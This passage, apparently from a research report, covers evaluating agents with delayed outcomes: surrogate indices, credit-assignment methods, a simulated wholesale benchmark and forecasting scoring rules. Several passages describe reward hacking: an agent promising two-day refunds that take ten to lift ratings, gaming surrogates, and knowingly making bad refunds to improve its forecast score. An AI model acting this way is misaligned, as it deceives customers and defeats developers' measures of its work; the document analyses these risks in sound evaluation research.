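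The key assumption, surrogacy, is that the action affects the outcome only through the early measurements, so once the analyst knows those measurements and the person's background, knowing whether the person received the action does not improve the prediction. The relationship between early measurements and outcomes must also be the same in the experiment as in the older records, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) calls comparability. Finally, the experiment must be sound, usually because it assigned people at random.

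Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California, for which they had nine years of results. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over the nine years. The estimate also had a standard error 35% lower than the one from the actual long-term results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) explains that a prediction can be more precise than the actual outcome because it leaves out variation unrelated to the action. That precision depends on the surrogacy assumption, and the standard error doesn't include the risk that the assumption is false.

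The formula also worked in other cities. According to the World Bank's Development Impact blog, data from Riverside predicted the link between early and long-term employment in three other Californian cities, but using records from Mexico to interpret a training programme in Guatemala would be more doubtful.

### When the surrogate improves and the outcome worsens

Suppose a retailer wants to predict whether a customer will order again within 60 days, and uses the customer's rating at the end of a chat as the surrogate. In its records, 60% of customers who gave a good rating ordered again, compared with 30% of the others. A new version of the agent promises refunds within two days, although they take ten. Customers like the promise, and the share of good ratings rises from 50% to 80%. When the money doesn't arrive on time, some stop buying from the retailer, and only 40% of those who gave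 a good rating order again.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Good ratings | 50% | 80% |
| Repeat orders predicted by the surrogate index | 45% | 54% |
| Actual repeat orders | 45% | 38% |

The index predicts a gain of nine percentage points, but the retailer loses seven. Surrogacy fails because the promise also affects orders by disappointing customers later, after they have given their rating. A second rating after ten days would probably catch the problem, but it would mean a longer wait. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant failed in a similar way when they trained it on immediate ratings.

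The index can mislead even without a broken promise. Suppose the new version is only friendlier, and repeat orders depend entirely on how loyal customers already were. Loyal customers give better ratings and order more often, so the retailer's records show a strong link between ratings and repeat orders. The index again predicts a nine-point gain, but repeat orders don't change.

According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), such hidden common causes lead the index to overestimate long-term effects. The index can even show a benefit when the true effect is harmful, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. That paper and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* each develop an index that is more robust to this problem, but both indices still need assumptions about unmeasured causes.

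### What online platforms have found

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Their standard problem was to use a week of data to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm would affect daily users over six months. They note that developers may face a similar problem when they adjust a chatbot's model or instructions.

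The experts largely agreed that an effect rarely changes direction between the short and the long run. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The experts also found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, the short-run version of the outcome itself, such as a week of daily use as a guide to six months of it. This surrogate isn't much help with rare events such as travel bookings, and it may not exist for a disputed refund.

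The exceptions tend to involve the quality of what users see. When Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and low-quality ad pages for a random group of users, they were more active by most measures after one month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, then rose above the comparison group's after three months. The Netflix comparison covered only two months, so it couldn't have caught a reversal as slow as Facebook's. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, partly because companies seldom run long experiments. The long experiments that do exist are also a biased sample, since teams usually stop experiments with obviously bad early results.

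Some of the experts' evidence counts against learning surrogates from ordinary records, as the retailer did in the example above. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, methods based on such records often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong. The experts preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments, by comparing each experiment's early effect with its long-term effect.

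That comparison can be misleading when chance puts more keen users in one group. Both the early and later results for that group will look better, so the analyst will see a link between them even if the change did nothing. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random, then measure the early effect in one half and the long-term effect in the other. Any real effect will be present in both halves, but chance differences in one half won't carry over to the other. Few companies have enough long experiments to build a surrogate this way, although even a few experiments can show whether an existing surrogate works.

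A surrogate that worked in past experiments can also fail once people optimize for it. One participant described a company that finds that users who are active on day 7 are more likely to be active on day 60. The company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, which raises day-7 activity but does little for day-60 activity. An agent trained on a surrogate would search for such shortcuts far more persistently than a product team does. Audits of the trained agent's tasks would show whether high predicted scores still go with good results.

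## A simulated wholesale business: crediting decisions for effects weeks later

Advertisers and online platforms usually want to know the effect of one click or one change. An agent that runs a business for months makes many decisions a day, all of which affect the same result. If a food wholesaler's profit falls in June, the cause could be a short delivery in May, a supplier the agent chose in April, or a wet month that kept shoppers at home.

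Minsky illustrated this credit assignment problem in 1961 with a chess program that wins a game after making perhaps a million internal decisions. Giving each decision a millionth of the credit works only if the decisions contribute almost independently to the win, which they don't in chess.

### Returns and temporal-difference learning

In reinforcement learning, the "return" on a decision is the sum of the rewards that come after it, and has nothing to do with returned goods. Many training methods discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

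return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a daily discount factor of 0.95, a $100 loss 21 days later counts as $34, because 0.95²¹ is 0.34. The agent would accept that loss to save $35 today. With a factor of 1, the loss counts in full.

The simplest way to learn from returns, called Monte Carlo learning, is to wait for each attempt to finish and use the actual total. It is slow when outcomes are late, and it is noisy because the total after one delivery includes the effects of everything else that happened that quarter.

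Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, explained it with a weather forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. Suppose the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. With a learning rate of 0.1, the method moves the forecast for days like Monday a tenth of the way towards Tuesday's:

0.50 + 0.1 × (0.75 − 0.50) = 0.525.

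A temporal-difference method can update the forecast on Tuesday. A conventional method waits until Saturday, then moves the forecast to 0.55 if it rains or 0.45 if it doesn't. In the headphones case, a temporal-difference method would have lowered its estimate for similar refunds when the inspector blamed the customer on 16 March, and raised it again after the card issuer's ruling in May.

The drawback is that earlier predictions are slow to reflect the final outcome. In the simplest version, if every prediction starts at zero and the only reward comes at the end, the first attempt changes only the prediction for the last step, and the second also changes the one before it. A decision 21 steps before the outcome gets no credit until the 21st attempt, and very little then. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved that the number of updates needed to correct errors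 in such predictions can grow exponentially with the delay.

### Moving the reward to the decision

RUDDER addresses this by redistributing the reward across steps. A neural network is trained on completed attempts to predict the final total at every step, and each step's reward is the change in that prediction. Suppose the network predicts a quarterly profit of $6,000 on Monday. On Tuesday the agent delivers less than a restaurant ordered, and the prediction falls to $5,200. Tuesday's decisions get a reward of −$800, although the restaurant won't cut its orders for weeks. If the quarter ends at $5,000, a final correction of −$200 makes the rewards add up to the true total. Because the total stays the same, the best policy does too, which isn't guaranteed when training on a surrogate.

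Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested the method on 52 Atari games. Its final scores were higher than a standard method's in 29 games and lower in 23, and it helped most in games with long delays, such as Bowling. A poor prediction can still slow learning by rewarding irrelevant steps, and the network had trouble with very long sequences.

Language-model training often doesn't divide credit between steps. Group relative policy optimisation, which compares several attempts at the same task, gives every step in an attempt the same credit for the final result, so a good early search is penalised if the final answer is bad. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second signal. It converts each step into numbers that represent its meaning, compares it with steps from successful attempts, and gives more credit to steps that resemble them. On questions that required searching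 for information, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged about 44% with this signal, compared with 39.5% under the standard method.

Those tasks were graded as soon as they ended, so the experiments don't cover outcomes that arrive weeks later. Judging steps by their resemblance to success could also mislead a returns agent. If most immediate refunds turn out to be right, an immediate refund will look like a good step even when the agent should have checked the customer's claim.

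### A 90-day buying desk

SMB Bench, a simulated wholesaler that Bansal and colleagues built, lets researchers study these effects directly. For 90 days, the agent buys fruit and vegetables and sells 18 to 20 products to walk-in shoppers and six restaurant and catering accounts. Each morning starts a new conversation, so the agent remembers only what it has written in its notebook. It can search sales records, compare suppliers' quotes, place orders and update its notes. It can also turn on "cover" for an account, which makes up any shortfall from a local market at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

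Several of the agent's decisions have hidden or delayed costs. When a shelf is empty, sales records don't show what shoppers would have bought. Emergency purchases use up cash that the agent needs for later stock. In some quarters, accounts that receive short deliveries gradually order less, and three weeks of 10% shortfalls reduce an account's volume by two-thirds. The grader calculates profit once, at the end. It deducts unsaleable stock and the future cost of lost business, so the agent can't improve its score by neglecting customers in the last few days.

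The 18 tasks cover six businesses, each under three conditions. Short deliveries don't drive accounts away in a normal quarter, but they do in a customer-loss quarter. In a supplier-shock quarter, short deliveries also drive accounts away, and the cheapest supplier becomes unreliable for orders placed from Day 21. On the first day, the agent sees the same information in all three versions of a business. If an agent protects its accounts more as the quarter goes on, the researchers can check whether it does the same in the normal version, where it has no lost customers to learn from.

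The simulator can also restore any morning exactly and continue from there with a different decision and the same later random events, which shows what would have happened otherwise (the counterfactual). A real wholesaler that sends a restaurant half its tomatoes can't find out what the restaurant would have ordered after a full delivery. It could compare restaurants that received short deliveries with restaurants that received full ones, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Choosing at random who gets a short delivery would even out those differences on average, but it still wouldn't reveal the effect on any one restaurant.

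### Most models lost to a fixed rule

Bansal and colleagues scored 859 quarters played by 16 models. They compared the models with a fixed buying rule that uses the last 14 days of sales, adjusts for empty shelves, and orders enough from the cheapest supplier to last until a day and a half after delivery. The rule earned an average of $6,412 per quarter, and only three models earned more.

| Buyer | Normal quarters | Customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters | All 18 tasks |
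|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10,145 | $6,551 | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $9,346 | $6,881 | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $12,545 | $4,640 | $7,275 |
| Fixed buying rule | $10,051 | $4,592 | $6,412 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $7,745 | −$8,426 | −$3,036 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$117 | −$12,942 | −$8,667 |

A scripted expert, which follows wholesalers' usual practices and covers every account from the first day, earned $10,795. DeepSeek made a reasonable profit in normal quarters but lost more than $8,000 in the harder ones, which shows how misleading a test without delayed effects could be. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in normal quarters but was barely ahead of the fixed rule in the harder ones, where its advantage could be due to chance.

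The researchers then read the notes and reasoning of nine models in 323 quarters where short deliveries would drive customers away. In 69 quarters (21.4%), the model wrote that its own shortfalls had caused orders to fall. In only 12 (3.7%), it also extended cover to all six accounts within three mornings. Grok 4.7 recorded the link in 26 quarters and never acted on it in time. On Day 33 of one quarter, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed the fall in orders to outside demand, and it didn't turn on cover until Day 71.

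The 3.7% figure makes the models look somewhat worse than they were. By Day 14 of the customer-loss quarters, Gemini 4 Argon had covered every account and GPT-6 Astra had covered 93.5% of the products its accounts ordered, so neither had much left to change. Written notes are also an incomplete record of why a model acted.

The matched quarters give firmer evidence. None of the nine models increased its cover clearly more when customers were leaving than in normal quarters. Between Day 14 and Day 88, Claude Fable 5.1 increased its cover by 13 percentage points in customer-loss quarters and by 26 points in normal quarters. The 13-point increase would look like learning without that comparison.

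One Gemini 4 Argon run did assign the credit correctly. It had covered two accounts on Day 2. By Day 10, orders from the other four had fallen by 40% to 50%, while the two covered accounts were ordering as much as before. The agent compared the groups and covered the remaining four that morning. This was in effect a small experiment, and it was possible only because the agent had treated the accounts differently.

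Replays showed that some of the missed actions would have helped. After weeks with many empty shelves, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 50 notes recommending larger stock orders, but raised their orders in only eight of those cases. When the researchers replayed the episodes with the recommended orders, quarterly value rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

### Other long simulations

A low final profit doesn't show whether an agent misunderstood the situation or understood it and acted badly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) separates these two cases in a 26-week stock-ordering task with hidden problems such as port congestion and failing suppliers. Each week the agent must explain its order in writing, and a language model checks whether the explanation names the real problem.

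An agent's skill score shows where its cost falls between those of two reference policies. The first orders up to a fixed stock level and ignores warning signs. The second sees the same information as the agent but also knows the simulator's true probabilities, which it uses to estimate the hidden problems. In one run, the first policy cost $9,101, the second cost $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 cost $8,539, so the agent's skill score was (9,101 − 8,539) ÷ (9,101 − 6,932) = 0.26.

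All four models named 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. Their average skill scores differed much more, at 0.62 for GPT-5.4, 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 5, −0.13 for Grok 4.5 and −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two models with negative scores would have done better to ignore the warning signs and follow the simple rule. Some errors were failures to act, such as when Claude stopped ordering by sea during a port blockage and ran out of stock. Others were overreactions, such as when DeepSeek kept paying for protection after a two-week canal closure had ended. Deb and Krishnan ran each model only once per scenario, but the gaps in average skill are large.

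The detection rate in STOCKTAKE is far above the 21.4% in SMB Bench, and differences between the tasks could explain much of the gap. STOCKTAKE's instructions describe the kinds of problem that can occur, and the agent's orders never cause them. In SMB Bench, the agent has to connect a customer's behaviour with its own decisions from weeks earlier.

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives agents $1 million and a simulated software company to run for 500 days. The researchers ran each of 16 models three times and reported the best result. Only Claude Fable 5 ($12.6 million), GPT-5.6 Sol ($11.3 million) and Claude Opus 4.8 ($2.4 million) finished with more than they started with. A rule-based program finished with $15.8 million, although the researchers had searched many versions of it for the best settings. Reporting only the best run also favors the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol went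 bankrupt in its other two.

Long delays don't explain all of these failures. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested still finished below its starting balance.

### Training from a stored morning

Bansal and colleagues also tried to train a better buyer, using the open model Qwen3.8-27B. Two earlier approaches had gone badly. In the first, they rewarded single decisions about restocking onions. The reward rose but 90-day profit fell, partly because products share delivery fees, storage space and cash. In the second, they trained an older Qwen model to copy 65,235 actions from the most profitable runs. When this model took over at Day 60 in 24 stored quarters, it broke down with errors in 17 and never beat the original buyer.

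The method they settled on starts from a recorded quarter played by another model:

1. The simulator replays the quarter up to a morning between Day 60 and Day 85.
2. Qwen takes over and plays to the end four times from that same morning.
3. Each continuation gets a reward of 1 if it finishes without an error and the quarter's profit beats that of the original run. Otherwise it gets 0.
4. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by that average. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the continuation.

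If one continuation in four wins, the average reward is 0.25. The winner's advantage is (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.25 = +3, and each loser's is −1. As in group relative policy optimisation, the model learns nothing when all four rewards are equal.

The comparison with the original run matters because some quarters are already in trouble by Day 60. In this example, the original buyer, Gemini 4 Argon, went on to lose $3,632, so a smaller loss counts as a success.

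| Continuation | Undelivered goods | Emergency purchases | Quarter's profit | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 19 kg | $1,997 | −$2,725 | 1 | +1 |
| Second | 30 kg | $2,893 | −$2,883 | 1 | +1 |
| Third, which turned off cover | 110 kg | $2,162 | −$3,725 | 0 | −1 |
| Fourth, which ran out of cash | 60 kg | $3,960 | −$3,737 | 0 | −1 |

All four continuations started with the same stock, customers and cash, so the agent gets neither credit nor blame for the first 60 days. But the method doesn't identify which later decision made the difference. Within a continuation, every action from the stored morning to the end of the quarter gets the same advantage, so any mistakes in a winning continuation get credit too. Starting later in the quarter leaves fewer decisions to consider, but also less time for delayed effects to appear.

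### Why rewards in dollars went wrong

With a reward of 0 or 1, beating the original run by $1 counts as much as beating it by $1,000. The researchers also tried using profit itself, in thousands of dollars, as the reward. Each continuation's advantage was its profit minus the average profit of the other three.

The trouble came from runs that crashed, for example because the model wrote a badly formed command or exceeded its output limit. The simulator scored a crash as a loss of $65,000. Suppose the fourth continuation above had crashed:

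| Continuation | Profit | Advantage with dollar rewards | Advantage with 0-or-1 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −$2,725 | +21.1 | +1 |
| Second | −$2,883 | +20.9 | +1 |
| Third, which turned off cover | −$3,725 | +19.8 | −1 |
| Fourth, crashed | −$65,000 | −61.9 | −1 |

The crash lowers the average so much that the third continuation is reinforced almost as strongly as the first. Training would reinforce its decision to stop protecting customers merely because another attempt had failed. With 0-or-1 rewards, the crash doesn't affect the other three.

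In the actual training, the surviving continuations in groups with a crash had an average advantage of about +15, even though some trailed the original run by more than $3,000. Some survivors had produced very long outputs and only narrowly avoided the limit, so training encouraged long outputs too. Over four updates from identical starting mornings, the share of runs that finished fell from 100% to 69% with dollar rewards, and was 94% with 0-or-1 rewards. The two versions also scaled their advantages differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of reward. The arithmetic still shows that giving a rare failure an arbitrary, very large penalty is dangerous.

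The simulator's $65,000 penalty for a software error overwhelmed the differences in buying decisions that the researchers wanted the model to learn. A returns desk could make the same mistake by mixing ordinary $80 refunds with an occasional $20,000 legal claim, although the claim may deserve that weight if it reflects a real cost.

### An uncertain gain on a new business

The researchers kept one business out of training and used it for the final test. The trained and untrained versions of Qwen each played 12 quarters with the same instructions. The trained version lost an average of $4,495, which was $1,489 less than the untrained version's average loss of $5,984. The standard error of that difference was $1,133, and an approximate 95% interval runs from $730 worse to $3,710 better for the trained version, so the training may not have raised profit.

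Results from a second business, which the researchers used to choose instructions and settings, are inconclusive. The trained version was ahead by $1,203, but only because one untrained run crashed and the researchers scored it as a loss of $25,000. Among completed quarters, the untrained version did $859 better, and that difference is also well within the margin of error.

The change in behaviour was larger. On the final test business, the trained agent turned off customer cover once per quarter on average, versus 5.8 times for the untrained version. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three in 12 to one in 12. These changes fit what the training rewarded, but they come from one trained model on one business.

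Protecting customers more reliably didn't make the business profitable. The trained agent kept too little stock and spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. About 90% of the trained agent's emergency spending covered goods it could have ordered earlier from a wholesaler on affordable terms. The researchers' instructions may have contributed to the shortages, because they told the agent to keep only as much stock as it could sell before the price dropped. A developer who looked only at the agent's decisions would have blamed the policy for a problem that the instructions may have partly caused.

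### What a simulator leaves out

A replay is only as accurate as the simulator's rules. Bansal and colleagues based theirs on public sales and price data and on advice from wholesalers, but they decided for themselves how quickly a neglected restaurant would leave. Real restaurants might complain first, forgive a good supplier, or leave after one bad delivery. The researchers also screened 42 candidate tasks and kept only delayed effects that did noticeable damage in at least four of the six businesses, so we can't tell from the results how often such effects matter in ordinary trade.

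A simulated returns desk would be harder to build because its customers have to talk. Fixed rules can determine how many tomatoes a restaurant orders, but a language model would probably have to play a customer arguing about a cracked hinge. Chen and colleagues' simulator determines almost all outcomes without language models, because in an earlier benchmark a supplier played by a model could reward an agent for unrealistic promises. A returns agent trained with a customer played by a model might likewise learn to make empty promises.

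A retailer could store real cases and restart the agent just before it decided on a refund. The retailer would know what followed the original decision, but would have to predict how the customer would have responded to a different one. It would still need to audit real refunds to check those predictions.

SMB Bench also leaves out disputes. The simulator calculates profit from its own complete records, and no restaurant or supplier can challenge the figure.

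## Forecasting tournaments: scoring probabilities on slow questions

A real election happens only once and can't be replayed like a simulated quarter. Forecasting tournaments therefore ask the same people many questions with fixed deadlines and average each person's scores. A developer could do something similar by having an agent that handles returns state the probability that each refund will turn out to be right.

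IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored one of the largest tournaments from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events. The Good Judgment Project, which started with more than 2,000 volunteers, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years.

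The volunteers answered 199 questions in that time. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. The ways of leaving that would count included resignation, electoral defeat and a lost confidence vote. Questions stayed open for 2 to 418 days, with an average of 102. Volunteers could change their forecasts as often as they liked until a question closed. The project scored each day's forecast, then averaged the scores over days and questions.

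The daily score was the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Mellers and colleagues also add the squared error for the "no" side, which doubles these scores to 0.02 and 1.62, so someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions gets 0.50.

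### What the winning methods gained

The project ran experiments inside the tournament. It gave some volunteers about 45 minutes of training in checking how often similar events had happened, averaging several estimates and watching for overconfidence. It also put some volunteers in online teams. After the first year, it moved the 60 best performers, the top 2%, into elite teams of "superforecasters". These are the second-year scores on the doubled scale, for questions open at least a month.

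| Group | Forecasts made in the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Individuals, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in their first week on a question as untrained individuals were in the last week. Volunteers chose which questions to answer, so these raw averages aren't a perfect comparison, but superforecasters were also well ahead when the researchers standardized scores within each question. Their advantage didn't fade in the second year, as it would have if they had just been lucky in the first. Some of the advantage probably came from effort, since superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question and ordinary team members made 1.6.

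The project then combined the individual forecasts. Its best algorithm gave more weight to some forecasters and to more recent forecasts, then pushed the combined probability away from 50%. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) credit this algorithm, the training and the teams for the project's lead over a simple average of the crowd's forecasts.

### Why honest forecasts get the best score

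Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p but states q. The Brier score will be (1 − q)² with probability p, and q² with probability 1 − p. The expected score is therefore:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

A forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports q expects a Brier score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Reporting any other probability worsens the expected score, so the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. For example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.25 by reporting 90%.

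Scoring the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, instead of its square, would encourage forecasters to exaggerate. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70%, but only 0.30 for saying 100%.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a correct forecast of 100% gets 0 and any other forecast gets a negative score. The expected score is p ln(q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p, where the expected score is highest.

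The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a large public forecasting site, explains that moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the logarithmic score by only 0.009 if the forecaster is right, but lowers it by 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong. Under the Brier score, the extra penalty for being wrong is 0.018. Metaculus uses logarithmic scores because it cares about rare, consequential events. It also limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, since a wrong forecast of 100% would score minus infinity.

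The proof assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event, which is false for an agent predicting the results of its own work. If a refund has an 80% chance of being right, an honest agent expects a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the refund is certain to be wrong and the agent predicts that, it gets a perfect score of 0. An agent rewarded only for its forecasts could therefore improve its score by making refunds it knows are bad, so the developer has to reward the quality of the refunds separately. This is less of a danger in FutureWorld, which uses the Brier score as a training reward for predicting outside events.

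### Scoring each day of a slow question

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the ideal evaluation as asking about future events and scoring the answers as results come in, but warns that this can take months or longer. Daily scoring rewards people for being right early and for updating when the news changes, though it doesn't shorten the wait.

Metaculus gives the example of a question that is open for five days and resolves yes. The example uses a logarithmic score, rescaled so that a 50% forecast gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 100.

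| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | None | 40% | 70% | 70%, unchanged | 80% | |
| Score | 0 | −32 | +49 | +49 | +68 | +27 |

A hundred daily scores on one question all depend on a single outcome. In September 2011, the Good Judgment Project asked whether there would be a deadly clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. Its best forecasters started at about 20% and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained individuals, although the teams did better overall.

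Averaging over only the days before the outcome is known creates a subtler problem. Suppose a question is due to run for two months. The event has a 20% chance of happening at the end of the first month and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance at the end of the second. The probability at the start is 36%. But if the event happens early, the first month's forecast makes up the whole score, while otherwise it makes up only half. The best forecast to state in the first month becomes:

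(0.20 + 0.5 × 0.16) ÷ (0.20 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 47%.

Metaculus avoids this by always dividing by the planned length of the question and entering zeros for the days after an early result. The first month then counts for half whatever happens, and 36% is again the best answer. The drawback is that people who correctly predict an early event get puzzlingly small scores. At a returns desk, a mistake may be discovered within days, while a good refund can be confirmed only after nine weeks. Without fixed weights, daily scoring would teach the agent to exaggerate the risk of a mistake.

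These remedies all need an outcome eventually, which the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament couldn't count on for events decades away.

### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

A mediocre forecaster can get an excellent Brier score by answering only easy questions. Metaculus's peer score prevents this by comparing people on the same question at the same time. It takes a forecaster's logarithmic score, subtracts the average of everyone else's and multiplies by 100. This is the calculation for three invented forecasters on one day of a question that ends in a yes:

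| Forecaster | Forecast | Logarithmic score | Average of the other two | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | −0.223 | −0.602 | +37.9 |
| Ben | 60% | −0.511 | −0.458 | −5.3 |
| Carla | 50% | −0.693 | −0.367 | −32.6 |

The peer scores on a question always add up to zero. Forecasters who want a high average still do best by reporting the probabilities they believe, because they can't change the scores subtracted from their own. In tournaments, a skipped question counts as zero, so forecasters gain nothing by answering a question that everyone finds easy.

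But the peer score depends on the competition. Ben gave the actual outcome a probability above 50% and still got a negative score. An agent could get a high peer score by beating weak rivals. Two agents that never answered the same questions can't be compared by peer score without some link between their rivals.

### How ForecastBench scores open questions

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a regularly updated set of 1,000 automatically generated questions. It has to compare AI models that arrive at different times and answer different questions. Nobody knows the answers when forecasters submit their predictions, so a model can't have memorized them. The researchers also put 200 of the questions to expert forecasters and members of the public.

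Each round now has 500 questions, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's data and code. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the rest are built from databases of things like share prices and economic statistics.

ForecastBench (2025) provisionally scores forecasts on open market questions against the crowd's current forecast. If a model says 80% and the crowd says 70%, the model's provisional score is the squared difference, 0.01. Once the outcome is known, it replaces the crowd's forecast, and the model's score becomes 0.04 if the event happened or 0.64 if it didn't.

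As the proof above shows, if 70% is the true probability, the model's expected final score is 0.01 + (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.22. The extra 0.21 is the same for everyone who answered the question, so the provisional scores rank forecasters correctly on average. If the crowd is wrong, they penalise a model for a more accurate forecast. They also give a perfect 0 to any model that copies the crowd. The crowd's forecast is a surrogate, and a developer who trained a model on it would be training the model to imitate the crowd.

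The current leaderboard adjusts for difficulty. For market questions, it takes each forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the squared error of the market's price on the day forecasts were due. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.0830 on questions where the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. The benchmark then adds the market's average error across all questions, takes the square root and converts the result to a "Brier Index". Epoch AI explains that 100 is a perfect score on this scale and 50 is what an uninformed guess scores.

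Dominus found that index scores from different dates aren't comparable. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024. The pool of questions had become harder for the market, which changed the conversion.

The index isn't a proper scoring rule either. A reader pointed out that, for a single question, it reduces to the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which rewards extreme answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, acknowledged the error. The leaderboard's order is unaffected because the benchmark averages the squared errors before taking the root, but using the index to train or reward an agent on individual forecasts would reward overconfidence.

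### Models and superforecasters in 2026

On 11 August 2026, a system from Cassi AI scored 76.6 on ForecastBench's market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters' median forecast. In the latest overall scores, from early July, the superforecasters were still first at 69.3, according to Lightning Rod's *AI Reaches Human Superforecaster Range*.

In October 2025, superforecasters were ahead of every model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from mid-July, reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

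Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the models are answering different questions from the ones superforecasters answered in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the comparison does depend on the adjustment for question difficulty. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

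In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) concluded in November that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions.

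The instructions for models on ForecastBench include the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and it is less clear how much the models add to it. Dominus calculated that submitting this price unchanged would score 70.9 on market questions. The benchmark's own baseline models typically score 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters looked clearly better, but their leads weren't significant after correcting for the number of entries tested.

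A returns agent could look like a good forecaster for the same reason. If the agent can see the warehouse inspector's verdict, the developer should compare its forecasts with a rule that repeats the verdict.

### What annulling a question does to scores

The China Sea question also shows how hard it is to write a question that covers every case. Mellers and colleagues say that a deadly clash required at least one civilian death. The victim was a coast guard officer, and the teams' poor scores show that the project counted the event as a yes. Someone who had forecast 10% could have argued that the death shouldn't count.

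When a question's wording is ambiguous, or nobody can establish the facts, tournament organisers often annul the question, removing it from everyone's record, including the scores for all the days it was open. This is fairer than guessing, but it can change the rankings. A forecaster with four Brier scores of 0.04 and one of 0.64 has an average of 0.16. If the organisers annul the question that scored 0.64, the average drops to 0.04. Forecasters who expect a bad score on a question therefore have a reason to argue that it is ambiguous, and the organisers should decide without considering who would benefit.

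Annulment also changes which forecast is best. Suppose a ceasefire has a 60% chance of clearly holding, a 20% chance of clearly collapsing and a 20% chance of ending in a disputed incident that annuls the question. Only the clear outcomes are scored, so the best forecast is 60 ÷ 80 = 75%. A reader who took 75% as the chance that the ceasefire would clearly hold would be too optimistic, because that chance is 60%.

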